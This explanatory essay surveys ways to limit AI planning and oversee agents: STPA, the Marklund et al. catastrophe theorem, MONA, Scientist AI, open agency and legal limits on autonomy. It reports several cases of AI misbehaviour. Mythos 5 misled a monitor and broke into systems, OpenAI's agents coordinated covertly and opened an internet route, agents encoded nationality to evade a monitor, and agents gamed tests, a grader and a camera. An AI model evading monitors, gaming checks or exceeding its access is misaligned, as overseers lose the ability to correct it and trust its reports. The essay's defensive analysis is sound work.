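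Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports this, but the model it describes is inside the agent, and overseers can't yet extract such models at a useful scale. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic version of their model as they learn, so that people can analyse it and detect when it no longer fits the environment. Even this would help only if the agent had no reason to leave things out of the version it shared.

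Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend using verifiers to compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and switching to a backup system when they diverge. An unexpected connection from the package service would have been a clear signal if something had checked for it and been able to stop the agents.

### STPA for AI agents

STPA needs no equations, which makes it easier than a safety filter to apply to AI. The analysts can treat the operators' decision to pause a group of agents as a control action and ask how it could be unsafe. For OpenAI's tests, the answers might look like this:

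| How the command can be unsafe | "Pause the agents" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Staff trace an alarm to agents communicating and let the run continue, as happened on 27 June |
| Given when it creates a hazard | An agent stops halfway through changing a system that people rely on |
| Given at the wrong time | Staff act on an alert only after the agents have broken in |
| Stopped too soon | Tests restart while a route to the internet is still open, as happened on 7 July |

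An analyst who already knows the outcome can easily fill in such a table, as with MCAS. For AI, drawing the control structure is more useful, because a planning agent can create connections that the designers didn't draw. An analyst who asked what an agent could write to the package service, and who else could read it, would have found the route the message board used, even without predicting the message board.

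Analysts should also be more suspicious of the feedback in the diagram than they would be for an aircraft. An agent writes much of the text that its monitors read and can choose what to put in it, unlike a faulty sensor on a 737. For example, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. An STPA diagram should therefore include an arrow from the agent to the monitor's judgement, and the analysts should ask what the agent could send along it by mistake or on purpose. They also need evidence about the agent's behaviour so they can decide which possibilities deserve the most attention.

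### The two analyses side by side

Alignment researchers can supply some of that evidence. In OpenAI's case, an engineer who had it would have known to include the grader, and anything that might reveal how it works, among the agents' possible targets. Engineers can in turn tell the researchers which of the actions they fear are possible with an agent's access, and how long people would have to respond.

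| | Control-theoretic analysis | Alignment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object studied | The loop between a controller and its surroundings | What a system is in effect trying to achieve, and how it interprets its situation |
| What people must specify | States, possible actions, limits on disturbances, and harm | What people want, and which behaviour would count as evidence of a different aim |
| Type of evidence | Proofs and calculations that hold within the description, and checks that the description fits | Training records, behaviour in tests and edited replays, signals inside the network, and theorems about broad classes of goals |
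| Effect of a more capable planner | None on an exact filter while the description holds, but a greater chance that the planner finds something outside it | A wrong aim becomes more dangerous, and tests become easier for the system to recognise |
| Failures it can miss | Harm that nobody defined, and routes missing from the description, such as the flaws in OpenAI's package service | Faults that don't depend on a goal, such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor or an LQG controller's thin margins, and the size and timing of the harm |

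## Proposals to limit how far a system plans

Some researchers would rather limit the planning itself than use a safety filter, which blocks some of the planner's actions but leaves the planner unchanged. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the strongest formal argument for a limit in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective does worse than an agent that acts at random.

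### Worse than acting at random

In the paper's model, the designer's true reward scores every possible outcome from −1 to 1. An outcome is a whole future history, such as everything a coding agent will ever see in its logs. The designer can't write down the true reward, so the agent gets a proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome and not on how it came about, which is what the paper means by "consequentialist". The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

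Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a randomly initialised neural network. The primordial value is the best average true reward from an agent that knows its environment but optimises a reward function chosen without any such information. They consider settings where the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial value, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

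Suppose a robot can run 1,000 programs. In 990 of them it falls over and lies on the floor, and each of the other ten wrecks the house in a different way. A robot that picks a program at random ends up on the floor 99% of the time. A robot that knows what every program does, and ranks the 11 outcomes arbitrarily, ends up on the floor only one time in 11. Ignorance is safe here because most programs achieve nothing. A competent robot chooses between outcomes instead, and most of the outcomes are bad. (This depends on how we count them, as Thorstad objected to a similar argument. If all ten wrecked houses count as one outcome, the robot ends up on the floor half the time.)

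Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with a proxy that rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. A random agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid would then be at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

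The random agent is harmless in this example partly because it has to get its changes accepted. Random commands sent straight to the circuit breakers could black out a city, and MCAS brought down two aircraft without any competence. The assumption that uninformed behaviour is safe therefore holds only for systems that can't do much damage by accident.

### How much the designer has to spell out

The main theorem gives a minimum for how much the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

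I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. The designer has to send at least that much. V† is the catastrophe threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. D measures the difference between two biased coins that land heads with those two probabilities. A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The attainability p is that chance for the outcome that is easiest to reach. The designer needs a list of roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

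The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good.

The minimum information the designer has to supply isn't always large. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the text of one novel. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that a single safe outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of them. For D alone to reach one terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about one part in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

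A figure that small makes sense only if nearly every exact history must be judged separately. Independent rewards make this necessary, because an agent that learns one history is good learns nothing about another that differs by a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which similar outcomes form groups that share a reward. They argue that grouping hardly helps, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they were independently attainable, a group of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, and the multiplier 1/p would fall from a million to 1.6.

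Real cases lie between these extremes. A vast number of histories fit the description "the lights stay on and the safety settings stay as they are", and a competent operator can nearly always reach one of them. The theorem shows that a safe fixed objective has a drawback, but the claim that this drawback makes it unworkable depends on how poorly agents generalise from one outcome to another.

### A limit that is both safe and useful

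Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker agent can do better than a random one. This agent still favours policies with a high proxy reward, but it is penalised for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A number λ sets how hard it optimises. Under what they call Goldilocks' law, some proxy and some value of λ will beat the contemporary value however few bits the designer can send, provided that some of the best uninformed policies really are better than others.

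Suppose an uninformed agent can't tell 1,000 policies apart. In fact 899 do nothing, 100 do useful work, and one exploits the proxy. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. In the paper's model, the chance of choosing a policy is proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy reward:

| λ | Does nothing | Useful work | Exploits the proxy | Average true reward |
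|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 27% | 61% | 12% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2% | 39% | 58% | −0.19 |
| 10 | Almost never | 0.5% | 99.5% | −0.99 |

At λ = 3 the average is about five times better than random choice, but the chance of the exploit has risen from 0.1% to 12%. The theorem concerns averages, so a limit that satisfies it may still be unacceptable to anyone who can't tolerate a single disaster. The theorem proves that a good limit exists but doesn't show how to find it, because the best value of λ depends on the true rewards, which the designer couldn't write down.

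This model does not represent a planning horizon. λ limits how fully the agent uses what it knows, so the result supports limiting capability in general rather than shortening horizons in particular. The paper's practical examples are stopping training early and keeping a language model close to its original version. Most deployed models have fixed parameters and don't explicitly optimise an objective while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe. They suggest that an agent that keeps learning what its designer wants might avoid the problem without losing capability.

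### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

An objective can also score actions directly instead of their outcomes. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a Google DeepMind training method that goes some way towards this. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes a reward earned at the end of a task back to the steps that led to it. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

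r(step) + approval(step),

where r is the immediate reward and approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing how things turn out.

In the heated room example, an overseer who sees no use in putting a heater beside the sensor gives that move no approval. The move then scores −6 and heating the room scores −3, so the agent heats the room. An overseer who knows that a cold night is coming can also approve of heating the house early, which a plain one-hour planner had no reason to do.

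Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence rewards or approvals at later steps. However, it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

Two of the three MONA experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs passed them. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that it never saw.

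In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and it almost never set off the monitor. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

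The third was the grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect double the reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the released data that a neural-network agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in this world. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it cheated again if it looked too far ahead. A range of horizons worked even with a lot of noise.

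### What MONA costs

A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because they considered those systems too weak and the stakes too low to justify losing such strategies. After the break-ins of 2026, that advice seems outdated, at least for agents that work with real credentials on real networks.

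The overseer must also avoid basing approval on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on how a frozen copy of the model finished the job, the agent again began encoding nationality in its tone, and the copy detected it. In the heated room, an overseer who checked the sensor at the end of the day would approve of moving the heater.

A good overseer may be hard to build. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have needed more training. The run is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe, because an agent that achieves almost nothing also doesn't cheat much.

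MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. It also removes only the incentive that this training would have created, so a model may still have longer-term aims that it picked up elsewhere. The theorem on one-step agents doesn't show that such agents lack a world model. Judging every step of a long task also takes a lot of work. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its break-in, and an overseer would have to judge each action in many training runs of that length.

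### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that has no goals of its own. Bengio, Michael Cohen and others proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design. Its core is a predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. The design has four parts:

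1. Software rewrites the training data. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date.
2. The predictor learns to assign probabilities that explain these records. For each claim that somebody made, it must also estimate whether the claim is true, so that it doesn't just learn to imitate what people write.
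3. Nothing that happens as a result of the predictor's answers feeds back into that round of training.
4. Before releasing an answer, an outer program asks the predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a listed harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer.

The third part deals with self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training that rewarded a predictor for accuracy about events it could influence would create the same incentive. LawZero illustrates the fourth part with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead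 to harm, so the user gets no answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The predictors compared must fit equally well because training is supposed to find good predictors, which are also extremely rare among randomly initialised ones.

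They argue that R is tiny, since a predictor would need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that C is modest, since nothing in training rewards those errors. These arguments give reasons to expect small values but don't measure them. The definition of "dangerous" also depends on what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it excludes hazards that can't be inferred from that data.

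The design isn't ready to build in full. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software that rewrites the data but don't supply an algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

### From predictor to agent

A predictor and a short program together make a planner. In the heated room, the program could list possible sequences of actions for the next eight hours, use the predictor to estimate the sensor reading after each, and carry out the sequence with the best score. An accurate predictor would show that warming the sensor produces a good reading, so the program would do that and the people would be cold again.

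Critics made this objection early. A comment on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a system that only grades chess moves, which becomes a chess-playing system as soon as someone uses its grades to choose moves. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it.

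Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't stop anyone from using the predictor in an agent. They want any goal to be in an outer program that people can read, rather than hidden in a neural network. This would help in the heated room, where anyone reading the program would see that it scores the sensor and could then add a second question for the predictor about whether the people will be cold.

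Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that holds up under optimisation might be enough to solve the alignment problem. They reply that their definition affects only the guardrail, because nothing trains the predictor to get around it. This reply is weaker for an agent built on the predictor, because an agent that searches thousands of plans will tend to find the ones the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

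In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio described newer research and said he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The proof published in July doesn't cover such agents.

### Open agency

The engineer Eric Drexler proposes dividing an agent's work among several AI systems. In this arrangement, which he calls an open agency, some systems propose plans, others judge them, and others carry out the plan that people choose. No single system then needs both a long-term goal and the means to pursue it.

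Anthropic's experiments after the 2026 break-ins give this idea some indirect support. Separate instances of Mythos 5 recognised real systems as real far more often than the instance carrying out the attack did. The separate instances hadn't read all of the attacking instance's instructions, but they had the advantage of having no plan to defend. A judge in an open agency would have the same advantage.

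The separation works only to the extent that its parts are independent. Two judges that are copies of one model may share a blind spot and approve the same bad plans. The roles also have to stay separate while the systems work, but OpenAI's agents organised themselves even though the company meant each to work alone.

### Limits in law

None of these designs would stop a company from building an ordinary long-horizon agent. In 2024 Cohen, Bengio and others proposed that governments prohibit the most dangerous ones. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) summarises their proposal, which concerns "long-term planning agents" that could plan over long periods far better than people can. Such an agent might deceive people or take them out of the loop to reach its goal, and it might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test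 was over. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should not permit developers to build these agents with enough training resources to make them dangerous. According to Osogami, training computation is the only specific criterion they suggest.

The EU AI Act also uses training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has extra duties. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵. Autonomy has a smaller role in the Act. The definition of an AI system mentions varying levels of autonomy, and the rules for high-risk systems require human oversight suited to the system's autonomy. The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether to impose the extra duties on a model below the threshold.

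The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models, and the code lists autonomy and long-term planning among the capabilities to consider. Neither the AI Act nor the code limits how long an agent may act alone or how far ahead it may plan.

Osogami objects that training computation misses much of what makes an agent capable, because agents increasingly do their reasoning after training. In OpenAI's tests, for example, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the message board, although their training was the same. Osogami proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before it has to consult a person. Developers would give a regulator the list of actions the agent can take, the limit, and evidence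 that shorter sequences are safe. If sequences of T − 1 actions have proved very low in risk, the regulator could allow T.

That last step is the weakest part of the proposal. An agent left alone in the heated room for one or two hours heats the room, but if a regulator extended the limit to three hours on this evidence, the agent would use the sensor trick. Pan and colleagues found similar sudden changes as they made their agents more capable. Testing every sequence of actions isn't possible either, since an agent with 20 actions to choose from at each step has about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions.

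Osogami also acknowledges that regulators would have to decide which actions count, perhaps only those that affect the outside world. When agents work together, the limit should apply to their combined actions, but Osogami has no solution for agents that begin to collaborate by chance. The agents on OpenAI's message board did roughly that, and their plans outlasted individual agents, so limiting each agent separately would not have limited those plans.

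### The pull towards agents

According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, companies aim to create virtual employees that can do practically any job a person can. Bengio argues that progress does not require agents, because a system that only predicts could still speed up science. But he also accepts, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), that most leading laboratories keep pursuing agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs.

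How much human work a limit adds depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours or an agent 2,000 actions, and each human check takes five minutes. A limit of 50 actions means 40 checks, or about three hours and 20 minutes of human work, so the agent still saves most of the labour. A limit of ten actions means 200 checks, or nearly 17 hours. The checks may also get worse as they become routine.

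Competition pushes developers to avoid even a limit with small drawbacks if their rivals can do without it. Anthropic released the more usable version of Mythos 5 and later regretted it, which shows how this can happen without anybody deciding to take a large risk. A law that applied to every company would remove some of this pressure, which is the best argument for regulating planning rather than leaving it to each developer.

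Wiblin reports that critics worry Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, could come too late to matter because the leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio now wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### Catastrophe without planning

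Automated systems can cause disasters without planning. MCAS followed a fixed rule and caused crashes that killed 346 people, and a grid controller with a bad rule could affect many more. A person with a harmful goal can also do the planning and use an AI system only for knowledge. A predictor that correctly answers questions about making toxins is useful to that person even if it has no goals. Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to withhold such answers, but Bengio and colleagues' proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

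This argument shows that limits on planning aren't enough, but they do address the narrower danger that Carlsmith described, in which a system works against the people trying to correct it. MCAS did not pose this danger, since operators could ground the 737 MAX fleet without resistance from it. For a fixed rule connected to something powerful, independent sensors and limits on what the rule can move are better precautions.

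### Measuring a horizon

Enforcing a legal or company limit on planning requires some way to measure how far ahead a system plans. Developers can set the exact horizon used in training. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards only for a fixed number of steps. But a short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. They point out that language models trained to predict the next fragment of text still produce coherent paragraphs.

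The length of a step is just as uncertain. A step could be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, and a single command can start a program that runs for a week. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. They add that for an agent far more capable than people, nobody may know how small a step would have to be.

Testers could try to infer an agent's planning horizon from its choices. In the heated room, the sensor trick becomes worthwhile from the third hour if the penalty for moving the heater is 6 points, and from the eighth if it is 20. An agent that uses the trick with the lower penalty but not with the higher one is therefore planning between three and seven hours ahead. This test works only if the agent knows about the trick and is willing to use it. An agent that has learned never to touch the sensor,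 or that suspects a test, would heat the room with either penalty and appear to have a short horizon however far ahead it planned.
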